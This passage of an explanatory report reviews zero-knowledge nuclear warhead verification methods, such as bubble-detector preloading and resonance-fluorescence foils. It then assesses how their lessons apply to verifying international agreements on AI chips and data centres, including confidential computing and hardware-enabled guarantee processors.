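Their first version for warheads used neutrons in place of marbles and needed an electronic counter that was still hypothetical. Their next paper, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston), replaced the counter with bubble detectors. These are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of a liquid that is above its boiling point but has not boiled. When a fast neutron hits a droplet, the droplet can turn into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so the neutron count accumulates over successive exposures without electronics. *Nature* published the full protocol in 2014.

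A machine fires 14 MeV neutrons through the closed container at an array of these detectors. The item blocks some of the neutrons, so the array would normally record a shadow picture of the warhead, which is secret. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads the detectors with the negative of that picture, putting more bubbles where the warhead lets fewer neutrons through. If the item matches the reference warhead, every detector ends up with the same total, agreed on by both sides. This total is the number that a detector with no preload would record with nothing in the beam.

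Suppose the agreed total is 5,000, as in the simulations that Glaser (2015) presented at Los Alamos, and the reference warhead yields 3,200 counts at one detector, so the host preloads 1,800. A true match then totals about 5,000, with a random spread (standard deviation) of √5,000, or about 71. An item that yields 2,900 counts totals about 4,700, which is 300, or 4.2 standard deviations, too low. A true match would deviate that much by chance in about 1 reading in 45,000.

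A smaller difference could go unnoticed. For example, an item that yields 3,150 counts is only 0.7 standard deviations low. The two sides can improve the test by using more neutrons, because the difference grows in proportion to the counts, while the spread grows only with their square root. Four times as many counts would double the number of standard deviations.

The preload has to be random because the spread of the totals could also reveal the secret. Suppose the host put exactly 1,800 bubbles in the tube every time. The totals would average 5,000, but only the 3,200 counts from the item would vary. Counts like these follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the square of the spread) equals the average. The spread would be about 57, and an inspector with 200 readings could square it to estimate the 3,200 to within about 10 per cent.

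If the preload also follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of 1,800, the variances add to 5,000. The sum of two such counts is a Poisson count, so the totals have the same distribution whether the preload averaged 1,800 or 4,000. The inspector could have produced equally informative numbers with a random-number generator. Preloading the tubes with a neutron source gives the preload this Poisson variation automatically.

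### Why the inspector assigns the detectors

If the host knew which detector would be used on a fake, it could prepare a matching preload, such as 2,100 for the fake that yields 2,900. To prevent this, the host has to prepare all the detectors before the inspector chooses which to use on the reference and which on the inspected item. The possible totals are as follows.

| Item | With a preload of 1,800 | With a preload of 2,100 |
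| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference, yielding 3,200 | 5,000 | 5,300 |
| Fake, yielding 2,900 | 4,700 | 5,000 |

If the host prepares one detector for each item, there is a 1 in 2 chance that the inspector pairs them the way the host needs. Otherwise both items fail. If the host prepares both detectors for the same item, the other item always fails. If it instead preloads both with a compromise value of 1,950, the totals would be 5,150 and 4,850, each about two standard deviations from the expected total, and repeated measurements would expose the difference. If the inspector chooses the pairing at random each round, the host has a 1 in 32 chance of passing five rounds.

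The odds are better for the inspector when there are more items. Philippe, Barak and Glaser calculate that a host hiding one fake among 25 items, alongside a genuine reference, would be caught with a probability of 96 per cent in one round. The general formula is in Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. For *n* items, including the reference, of which *s* are fakes, the host's chance of escaping is at most

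1/C(*n*, *s*) + *β* × (1 − 1/C(*n*, *s*))

Here C(*n*, *s*) is the number of possible choices, as before, and *β* is the chance that a wrongly paired item passes anyway. With ten items and *β* of 0.1, a host with one fake escapes detection 19 per cent of the time. The chance is the same with nine fakes, because the host then needs the inspector to give the one detector that differs from the others to the reference. With five fakes the chance is just over 10 per cent, nearly all of it due to *β*.

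A wrong pairing also reveals part of the secret picture, because the totals no longer hide the preload. The protocol protects the secret only if the host presents identical items and prepares the detectors properly. The risk of a leak deters cheating, but an honest mistake can cause one too.

### The experiment with metal cubes

In 2013 Glaser, Barak and Goldston reported only computer simulations. They modelled 367 detectors, an agreed total of 1,000 and a British test object made of nested shells, including 7.75 kilograms of tungsten. The fake had lead in place of the tungsten. They set the test so that 5 per cent of genuine items would fail and need retesting. At that setting, readings from 60 to 65 detectors were enough to detect more than 99 per cent of the fakes.

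In the 2016 experiment, Philippe and colleagues used real neutrons at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Their "warhead" was a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood, with a row of seven bubble detectors behind it. Each exposure lasted about four minutes and was set to produce about 120 bubbles, because when a detector held more, the bubbles hid one another in the photographs used for counting. The team repeated each measurement ten times and added up the results, for an agreed total of 1,191.

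To score an item, they squared each detector's difference from 1,191, divided each square by the expected variance, and added up the seven results. A genuine item should score about 7 on average.

| Item | Score | Chance that a genuine item would score at least this much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same pattern as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Pattern reversed left to right | 453 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
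| One steel cube added or removed | 133 and 88 | About 3 in 10¹⁶ or less |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The aluminium cube was the hardest change to detect. A rule strict enough to reject it would also reject about 1 in 77 genuine items, and each failure could expose part of the preload. Philippe and colleagues recommend a tighter criterion or repeated tests for such cases. If the measured difference is typical, four times as many bubbles would raise the score to about 50, and a genuine item would score that high far less than once in a million tests.

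The totals for the matching item varied as much as expected, which is consistent with an inspector learning nothing. But the expected variance still depended on the secret, because the team had to measure the reference to prepare the preload, and random errors in that measurement added a variance equal to the secret reading. Philippe and colleagues, who measured the reference ten times, point out that a host can make this added variance as small as it likes by measuring more often.

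The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. At 14 MeV, neutrons pass through uranium-235 and uranium-238 in much the same way, so a host might replace a valuable isotope with a cheap one undetected. The Princeton researchers propose adding detectors to the side to pick up neutrons from fission. They also propose using lower-energy neutrons, because the two isotopes respond to them more differently.

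### Encrypting a measurement with a foil

*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp et al., 2016) proposes a method, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that distinguishes isotopes directly. The method uses nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which a nucleus absorbs a photon of a very specific energy and then emits one. These energies differ for each isotope.

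1. A machine fires a beam of X-rays with a wide range of energies through the warhead. Each isotope in the warhead removes some of the photons at its own energies.
2. The remaining beam hits a foil that contains the same isotopes, in amounts that only the host knows. The nuclei in the foil absorb some of the remaining photons at those energies and emit new ones.
3. Germanium detectors record the photons from the foil. Thick lead prevents them from recording radiation directly from the warhead.

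The height of each peak therefore depends on both the warhead and the foil. As an invented example, suppose the warhead lets through half of the photons at one energy, and the foil would give 2,000 counts without the warhead. The inspector sees 1,000 counts, but would see the same if the warhead let through a quarter and the foil gave 4,000. If a fake contained none of the isotope, the count would rise to 2,000. The inspector compares each item with a reference warhead using the same foil, and so can detect a difference without knowing the composition of the warhead or the foil.

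The inspector can also check for fakes that contain the right isotopes in the wrong shape by measuring the items at several random angles. If the host used the same foil at every angle, the inspector could divide one reading by another to cancel out the foil and learn how the warhead's thickness varies. To avoid this, the host can use a different foil for each angle.

In simulations by the MIT group, summarised in slides by Danagoulian, replacing weapons-grade plutonium with uranium-238 changed the signal by 107 standard deviations. Replacing the weapons-grade plutonium with fuel-grade plutonium, which contains more plutonium-240, changed the signal by 14.6 standard deviations.

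Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) tested the central measurement in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*. They had no warheads, so they put 3.18 millimetres of depleted uranium, which is mostly uranium-238, between two layers of plastic that stood in for explosives. The fake had 5.29 millimetres of lead instead, which matched the uranium's mass per unit area to within 1 per cent, so an ordinary X-ray measurement might have confused the two. The foil was made of uranium and aluminium plates. The team also tested a target with twice as much uranium, a fake with twice as much lead, and a partial fake with half the uranium replaced.

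To compare a candidate with the reference, they added up the rates of six uranium peaks to get a total *T* for each, and calculated

*ν* = (*T* of candidate − *T* of reference) / √(*δ*² of candidate + *δ*² of reference)

where *δ* is the uncertainty of each total. If the reference gave 1,000 ± 20 and the candidate 1,100 ± 20, *ν* would be 100/28, or about 3.5. A positive value means that more photons reached the foil, which suggests that uranium is missing. Vavrek and colleagues conclude that the method can distinguish genuine objects from fakes with high confidence in realistic measurement times. They still have to extrapolate from uranium-238 to uranium-235 and plutonium.

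They also acknowledge that the method is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees a whole spectrum and it is uncertain how much someone could deduce from it. For extra protection, the host can put "encryption plates", made of warhead materials in amounts the inspector doesn't know, in front of the warhead. The experiment left the plates out to keep the beam strong, so it did not test how much they would slow the measurement.

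The MIT method still uses germanium detectors and digital electronics. Its advantage over an information barrier is that the electronics never process a secret if the foil hides enough. Inspectors can then look at the raw data and check the equipment as thoroughly as they like, including for a hidden switch that an information barrier could conceal.

MIT researchers have since tried similar methods with neutrons. Hecla and Danagoulian (2018), in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, simulated a system that revealed nothing about isotopes or geometry but readily detected fakes. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, showed experimentally that the approach is feasible.

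### Objections and replies

Bubble detectors have no electronics, but a host could still rig them by supplying tubes that already contain 5,000 bubbles and no longer respond to neutrons. Any item would then pass. In the protocol that Philippe and colleagues describe, the host makes more detectors than it needs, and the inspector chooses which to use and takes the others home to test. After the inspection, the inspector selects some of the used detectors. The two sides remove the bubbles by applying pressure, then expose the tubes to neutrons again to see whether they work. The host can allow this after a match because the tubes no longer reveal the preload. By contrast, inspectors could not examine the processor in the UK–Norway device after a measurement.

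The host still worries that a good laboratory might be able to tell the preload from the measurement, because neutrons can also make the tube itself slightly radioactive and bubbles might change with age. Philippe and colleagues assume that the inspector can only count the bubbles, which is reasonable if the tubes stay in view of both sides but less so if the inspector takes them home. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) proposes a sensor without electronics that is meant to be easy to authenticate. If nobody can copy a particular sensor, the host cannot secretly swap it for a doctored one.

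Some electronics also remain around the detectors. In the 2016 experiment, commercial software counted the bubbles in photographs, though the team checked the results by eye on large prints. The neutron source has to deliver exactly the agreed dose. If it failed before the measurement began, the tubes would show only the preload, and the inspector would see a negative of the secret image. Each side can monitor the source with its own instrument, and in principle the host could check the dose before anyone looks at the tubes.

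*Zero Knowledge Protocol* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues), a review by a panel at Sandia, describes several more ways an honest host can leak secrets. One is poor alignment. Suppose the warhead always sits slightly to one side of its expected position, so that one detector averages 5,100 and its neighbour 4,900. A single measurement would hardly show this, since each count is only 1.4 standard deviations from the expected 5,000. Averaging 25 measurements reduces the standard deviation to 14, and the inspector can then tell that the edge of some component lies between the two detectors.

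Marleau and colleagues and the Princeton researchers both suggest shuffling the detectors before the inspector counts the bubbles. The inspector could still see that some totals were wrong, but not which detector positions they came from. The panel warns that even the size of the variation might be sensitive. The host could look at the results first and withhold any that revealed too much, but this would weaken the inspector's position, because a cheating host could withhold evidence of the cheating.

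The panel also doubts that inspectors could repeat the test often enough. A computer can run a cryptographic proof many times in seconds, but each neutron measurement might take tens of minutes to hours, and the panel thinks many more than a few tens of measurements per item would probably be impractical. Testing many items at once helps, as the 25-item example shows. Inspectors would also want to see the system reject a fake, but that would expose the preload. The host could demonstrate a rejection with unclassified objects, as Philippe and colleagues did with their cubes, but that would not show how well the system detects a fake that closely resembles a warhead.

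Like all template measurements, these methods need a genuine reference item, and the panel saw no way to avoid this. The Princeton protocol makes the problem harder than TRIS does, because the reference warhead must be available at every inspection, so the inspector must keep track of it for years. Vavrek and colleagues would take the reference from a deployed missile, chosen at random during an unannounced visit. They consider the complete solution an open question because it depends on classified knowledge of how a state handles its warheads.

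More recent work has applied cryptography to other parts of the problem. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* is about having a neural network judge measurements while they remain encrypted. This protects the data during the analysis, but the host and inspector would still need to trust the device that takes and encrypts the measurements. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a protocol for tracking warheads, with a working prototype. A state commits to its records cryptographically, then proves that they comply with a treaty without disclosing sensitive operational details. The protocol combines hash functions so that the two sides don't have to rely on the same one, and the prototype includes the Russian standard, GOST. This could make it harder to alter the history of a reference warhead. But the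 protocol works with declarations, so inspectors would still need to measure an object to check whether it matches its record.

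## What carries over from warheads to AI chips

Using warhead research to judge AI verification is an argument from analogy, and it has four premises.

1. Two parties distrust each other, and each would cheat or spy if it could get away with it.
2. The inspector has to check something that contains a secret.
3. Both sides depend on the same instrument for the check.
4. A small answer, agreed in advance, is enough to show whether the host has complied.

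If all four are true of AI chips, data-centre inspectors will face the same obstacles as warhead inspectors, such as hidden switches and the dispute over who handles the machine last. The same remedies should also help.

The premise about distrust is the easiest to accept, but it supports a narrower analogy than it seems to. Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Nuclear experience can help with how to inspect a data centre, but it is poor evidence about whether a rival would agree to an inspection. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equally strong and vulnerable. A state that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has no comparable reason to limit itself.

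### From a container to a data centre

A warhead inspection involves a declaration, an item, a signature that a detector can measure, a secret and a result. Each has a rough counterpart in a data centre.

| | Warhead | AI data centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declaration | This container holds a warhead | These chips ran this job, with this code and data, for this long |
| Item | A sealed object | A workload on a known set of chips |
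| Signature | Gamma rays and neutrons | Network traffic, power use, records signed by the chips |
| Secret | Masses, shapes, isotopes | Weights, training data, methods |
| Result | Pass or fail | The declaration is true, and the job obeyed the rule |

The comparison is weakest for the item being verified and its signature. An inspector who doubts a reading from a warhead can ask for another, because the warhead is still there. Once a workload ends, the chips may hold nothing that shows what they did, so the inspector depends on evidence recorded while it was running.

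The host also cannot stop plutonium from emitting gamma rays or change their energies, though it can shield the plutonium or add other sources. In a data centre, the host's own software produces most of the signature, and the host can encrypt the traffic or pad it with meaningless data. Power use is more like radiation, because a chip cannot calculate without electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing power readings with the host's declarations to look for large undeclared jobs. Simple readings may also distinguish training from inference, but they are too coarse to show whether a particular kind of training broke a rule.

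A data-centre inspector can check a computation by repeating it on the right chips, an advantage over the warhead inspector, who cannot build a second warhead to see whether it gives the same reading. If the host has kept the code, the data and some intermediate weights, the inspector can use trusted chips to re-run a randomly chosen stretch of the training and compare the results.

### Which checks need a shared instrument

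Baker and colleagues divide verification into four claims that an inspector has to check:

- The host really did the work it declared.
- That work obeyed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large job.
- There are no hidden data centres.

They consider only large-scale work, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

A host that wants to cheat will lie about whatever the inspector is worst at checking. Suppose, with invented figures, that inspectors catch a false declaration 95 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 40 per cent of the time. The host would build the hidden data centre, and a better instrument in the declared one would not help. Baker reports that an early inspection system for civil nuclear material had this problem. It concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although the weapons programmes were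 exposed by other means or abandoned before they produced a weapon.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which should be able to check all four claims by itself if states implement it fully.

| Layer | Evidence | Equipment both sides must rely on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what the chips ran | The AI chips themselves |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The taps, and computers to analyse the samples |
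| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar readings, plus re-runs of declared work | The sensors, and a secured group of computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | None |
| Interviews | Staff answers, and contradictions between them | None |
| National intelligence | Satellites, intercepts, informants | None |

So the premise of a shared instrument holds for half of the layers. Of these, the security features fit it least well, because the same chips run the computations and produce the evidence about them. A rival state may have designed or made those chips, and their makers have usually put speed before security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this approach as still needing research and development before governments could rely on it.

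Taps and sensors are separate devices, which designers can keep simple and both sides can examine. For the analysis, Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster that works like a room-sized information barrier. The inspector supplies and guards the computers inside. The host controls the surrounding space, including the cables and anyone leaving, and lets out only the agreed result.

The other three layers depend on people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini, so a secret violation might involve many potential informants. But a state could use a small, carefully vetted team, and AI systems that write code may reduce the number of people such a team needs.

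Inspectors can also do without some instruments if the host gives them more access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order" and suggests that physical inspection can often replace technical devices. For example, inspectors could count chips and install cameras. But giving inspectors more access raises the same conflict with secrecy that Field Test 34 exposed in 1967.

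### Whether a small answer is enough

A pass-or-fail result works well for checking a limit on the size of training runs, but less well for checking a rule about dangerous capabilities. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, so an inspector who finds it has found a violation. The same AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so the inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous. An instrument can reduce a test score to a pass or a fail, but the two states must first agree that the score measures the danger.

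*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) rejects the analogy altogether. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China advanced chips instead of negotiating, and they note that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the section that makes this argument. Arms control, they argue, counts and caps weapons, whereas AI is a general capability. The same model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". They conclude that meaningful verification against a hostile state is almost impossible.

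This is a strong objection to rules about how people use a finished model, since counting chips would not reveal a phishing campaign. It is weaker against a limit on large training runs, which need a lot of hardware for a long time. Dodge and Hochberg's policy also requires governments to keep track of chips. They admit this is hard, and cite a case in Singapore in which prosecutors charged three men over allegedly false claims about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. The case is evidence about hidden chips, which an instrument in a declared data centre would not detect anyway.

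### Large secrets, small secrets and slow leaks

A few numbers about a warhead may be worth stealing. Ten yes-or-no answers can fix a value to about one part in a thousand, so twelve such values take about 120 bits. A model with a trillion weights, at 8 bits each, takes 8 trillion bits. The table compares a hypothetical instrument, rigged to leak a secret through its 10,000 one-bit verdicts a day, with a hidden channel that carries one megabit a second.

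| Secret | Size in bits | 10,000 verdicts a day | One megabit a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twelve warhead measurements | 120 | 17 minutes | About 0.1 milliseconds |
| A 1,000-character note on a training method | 8,000 | 19 hours | 8 milliseconds |
| 100 pages of such notes | 2.4 million | 240 days | 2.4 seconds |
| A trillion weights | 8 trillion | 2.2 million years | 93 days |

The verdicts alone carry data too slowly to ever leak the weights. A thief would need a faster channel that nobody had noticed, and one megabit a second is slow for a computer network. A host that mainly wants to protect its weights should therefore worry less about the verdicts than about radio signals, spare wires and anything else that could carry data quickly.

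Honest verdicts leak much less than the table suggests, because the inspector can usually predict them. If a proportion *p* of the verdicts are fails, in no particular order, each verdict carries on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

With one fail in a hundred, this is about 0.08 bits, so 10,000 verdicts carry about 800 bits a day instead of 10,000.

Small AI secrets are still exposed. A laboratory may spend months discovering that a certain training method works, and a competitor could learn it from a short note. Secrets can also leak indirectly. Daley warns that a series of routine reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that patterns in chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images and job advertisements, or store them until it had better tools to analyse them.

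Data-centre inspectors, unlike warhead inspectors, want to stop the host from communicating with its own machines, because the host might secretly train a forbidden model in a monitored cluster and then try to get it out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a host hiding data in a model's ordinary answers could, in the worst case, send out tens of megabits a second, enough to remove a very large model in a few days. By faking hardware failures, the host could send only about a thousand bits a day.

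Cankaya and colleagues think trying to block every leaked bit is probably futile. Limiting the rate of a leak can keep a model's weights from getting out, but it can't stop a short message. At a thousand bits a day, leaking the trillion weights would take over 20 million years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about six hours.

### Continuous, fast and changeable

A warhead measurement lasts minutes or hours, and the equipment then goes back under seal, but a data centre runs continuously for years. Continuous inspection has a precedent in the INF Treaty, under which thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who describe this case, analysed 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties and found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight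 to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. For AI, they recommend continuous monitoring, with site visits when something looks wrong. But the inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for a large missile on a truck, which is easier to recognise than a forbidden workload in a stream of encrypted data.

Very simple electronics, one of the best ideas from warhead research, are too slow to read a data centre's network traffic. The Princeton team's Apple IIe handled about 2,000 gamma rays a second and sorted each into one of 256 channels, which amounts to 16,000 bits a second. According to Cankaya and colleagues, a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, about six million times as much. A 1 MHz processor would have to handle 100,000 bits per clock cycle. Inspectors might still use very simple electronics in a power meter.

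AI workloads also change much faster than warheads. A warhead design can stay in service for decades, so one template works for years, and the machine that Los Alamos demonstrated in 2000 could keep its programs in permanent memory. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months and inspection rules to need continual revision. The instruments would then need updates, each of which is a chance to tamper with them. A host could also write its training code to produce false readings, whereas a bomb designer can only rearrange materials.

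Leaving the equipment unchanged can also be expensive. Baker and colleagues note that engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in a chip's hardware after manufacture. If the verification features are part of the AI chips, the owner may have to replace the chips to fix a flaw. Replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Many of the secrets in a data centre belong to its customers. Daley observes that one cluster may serve commercial customers, researchers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. These customers might object to an instrument that both governments accept, and they would certainly object if their service stopped during an inspection.

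The size of a data centre does make random selection more effective. In the earlier example with ten warhead detectors, the host needed to alter only one. Suppose that a data centre has 10,000 power sensors, one for each server, and that the host must alter at least 100 of them to hide a forbidden training run. If the inspector dismantles 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one altered sensor is about 95 per cent, provided that dismantling reveals the alteration. This advantage disappears if all the evidence passes through a single device at the entrance to the network, because the host then needs to alter only that device.

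### Whether three decades of work failed

Cankaya writes in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic systems that both sides could trust, and failed. The post quotes a review that identified "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes authentication as an open problem in arms control. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that an information barrier moves the problem from the warhead to the barrier. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, also sets a limit in principle, since it shows that no single procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will behave in a given way, such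 as leaking data. Researchers may still be able to prove that one short program is safe, especially if it was written to be easy to check, but this is much less likely for a large commercial system.

Methods for detecting tampering are still improving. Vavrek and colleagues propose that the inspector run the detector through a secret, random series of settings, including false dates, and record the results before handing it to the host. When the host returns the detector, the inspector repeats the series and looks for differences too large to be chance. In laboratory trials this exposed two kinds of tampering. In one scenario, the host changes a shared piece of software so that the detector counts a random 10 per cent of gamma rays twice during the hour of the inspection. A weapon with a tenth of its fissile material missing could then pass. An inspector who checked only the measurement program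 would miss the change, because it is in a different file. The method assumes that nobody had tampered with the detector before the first run, and it would miss tampering that is triggered only under sufficiently rare conditions.

The record of information barriers in warhead verification is mixed. Hosts have trusted them enough to use them on real weapon components, as the United States did in front of Russian visitors in 2000, but no rival state has authenticated such a barrier and then made a treaty depend on its results.

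No treaty has required a rival to do so, either. New START used neutron counters mainly on objects declared non-nuclear. According to Vavrek and colleagues, inspectors authenticated the counters mostly by checking that they responded to a radioactive source, and did little or nothing to check the software for tampering. The Trilateral Initiative might have forced governments to go further, but it ended before resolving authentication.

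A treaty would have required two governments to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Daley recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgement of this kind. A method can likewise be "accepted" without proof that a machine has no vulnerabilities, if both governments consider the remaining risk small enough.

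The absence of a treaty does not fully explain the lack of good ways to verify warheads. Technical work can come before political agreement. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Governments may also have avoided limits on warheads partly because they knew no good way to check them.

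Researchers have not found a way to prove that a complex chip has no hidden function, and a treaty would not have changed that. No rival government has had to decide whether to accept less than proof, so it is unknown whether one would. The lack of proof is a bigger problem for AI than for warheads, because AI chips are far more complex. But under the rules that Baker and colleagues have in mind, inspectors would only need to catch large violations, so they might be able to tolerate more doubt about any one device.

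### Questions to ask about any device

Warhead research suggests five questions for anyone who proposes a device for checking AI chips.

1. What leaves it? The designer should count every output over the life of the agreement, including the timing of messages and the pattern of failures. Daley wants independent tests of how much a rival could learn from repeated answers and from combining them with other data. In a data centre, the tests should also cover what the host could smuggle out.

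2. Who built it, and who handled it last? *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that a secure enclave, a protected area inside a chip, keeps its promises unless the company running the computer and the chip's manufacturer conspire. An ordinary customer can reasonably assume that they won't. An inspector from a rival state cannot, because the host government may be able to give orders to both.

3. How much must each side trust? *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares several methods on this point. Enclaves require trust in the manufacturer. If several providers run the same job and compare answers, at least one must be honest. Spot checks give only statistical confidence. Cryptographic proofs do not depend on trusting the hardware, but they are expensive to compute. It also matters how many parts could ruin the result on their own.

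4. What serves as the reference? If the inspector re-runs a job on the host's type of chip, a flaw hidden in that type might affect both runs. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host could translate its code for the inspector's own chips, or that the inspector could imitate the host's chip in software. One expert they interviewed put the extra cost of imitation at around 10,000 times, so it would be practical only for tiny samples.

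5. What happens when it fails? The Los Alamos barrier cut its own power, which protected the secrets and cost the host little more than a delayed measurement. If a broken network tap shuts down a data centre, an inspector could use it for sabotage. If the data centre carries on without the tap, a host could break it whenever it had something to hide. The agreement therefore has to set a limit on unmonitored time and say what follows a suspicious failure. Baker and colleagues list some responses in order of severity, from a request for clarification through closer inspection to a temporary shutdown or a partial penalty.

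## Devices that rely on a chip both states trust

Several proposals for AI verification need a mutually trusted chip, meaning a processor that both host and inspector accept as free of hidden functions. In confidential computing, this is the AI chip itself, which signs a record of the software it ran. In a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, it is a second processor that monitors the AI chip from inside a sealed case.

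### A chip that signs for its own work

Confidential computing is a commercial technology for processing private data on somebody else's computer. It depends on digital signatures. Each chip holds a secret number, called a private key, that it uses to sign data. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, which does not reveal the private one. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) explains that a chip can prove to outsiders that it is, for example, a genuine Nvidia chip with the latest security updates. Engineers call this proof attestation, and confidential computing extends it to the code running in a protected area of the chip.

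*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the company EQTY Lab wants to use this technology to document AI training.

1. The manufacturer gives every chip a private key and keeps a list of the matching public keys.
2. When a computer starts, its main processor and its AI chip sign a record of the first software loaded, along with a temporary key.
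3. The temporary key signs all the code and data that the developer then loads for training.
4. The developer gives an auditor detailed logs of the software and data, and the auditor checks them against the signatures.

The last step would show a foreign inspector everything the host wants to hide. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a program could check the logs and sign a certificate that the job obeyed the rule. The inspector would see only the certificate, much as the Russian delegation at Los Alamos saw only the lights.

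A valid signature shows that somebody used the private key, so it is evidence about the chip only if no copy of the key exists outside the chip. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists what a user has to take on trust, including that the factory made the chip according to its secure design and that neither the manufacturer nor anyone else learned the key during manufacture. A manufacturer with a copy could sign a false record on an ordinary computer, and the inspector could not tell it from a real one.

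Where the chip is made determines which side has more to fear from it. The inspector has to worry that a chip made in the host's country will produce false records, while the host has to worry that one made in the inspector's country has a hidden way to leak data or shut the chip down. The same chip could therefore be fairly easy for one side to accept and nearly impossible for the other.

The host also keeps the chips in its own building for years. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia did not claim in April 2025 that its version of confidential computing could resist sophisticated physical tampering. Researchers also sometimes find serious flaws in such systems that an attacker can exploit without opening the chip. Petrie and Aarne conclude that the technology may be good enough for domestic regulation, because a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to defeat it. They think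 it would probably fail against a sophisticated attacker with unrestricted access to the hardware, and a host state would be such an attacker.

Signed records also do not stop the host from running other software on the same chips at other times. The inspector needs other evidence, such as power readings, to account for the time the records do not cover.

Commercial demand is extending the technology to larger systems. In early 2025 Nvidia's version worked only within a single server. In the Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia showed in January 2026, it covers a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 main processors and encrypts all the links between them, according to the TechVerda blog post *Nvidia's Rubin*. This should make it easier to document a large job, but it gives a rival state no new reason to trust the factory. Aarne describes the existing tools as a patchwork without precise standards, and a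 treaty would need such standards to specify what each side must install.

### A second processor in a sealed case

FlexHEG would reduce the need to trust a large commercial chip by adding a smaller, open one. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned a three-part study of the idea. In the first part, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose placing a "guarantee processor" in the same case as one or more AI chips. A monitored training run could work like this:

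1. The host declares which AI chips will work on the job and which of them will exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor encrypts the data leaving its AI chip and gives the key only to the approved recipients. Other chips cannot read the data, and so cannot secretly join in.
3. While the job runs, the guarantee processor monitors what enters and leaves the AI chip and, for example, counts the calculations.
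4. The guarantee processors combine their counts and sign a statement that the training took fewer than an agreed number of operations. The exact number stays secret.
5. If the states have agreed to enforcement as well as verification, the guarantee processors can refuse to continue a job that breaks the rule.

In the design that Petrie and Aarne favour, all the AI chip's data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor, so the inspector does not have to know how the AI chip works inside. But the guarantee processor has to be fast. They estimate that encrypting an Nvidia H100's traffic with the wider network would take computing power equal to about 0.5 per cent of the H100's own. The figure is about 3 per cent for its fast links to neighbouring chips and 11 per cent for its memory traffic.

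The case has to stop the host from bypassing the guarantee processor or extracting its private key. One option is a mesh of fine conductors in the walls. If someone cuts the mesh, its electrical resistance changes, and a sensor triggers the erasure of the keys. The same sensor could permanently disable the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. If an agreement only requires verification, Petrie and Aarne think a simpler case that shows inspectors if someone has opened it would be enough.

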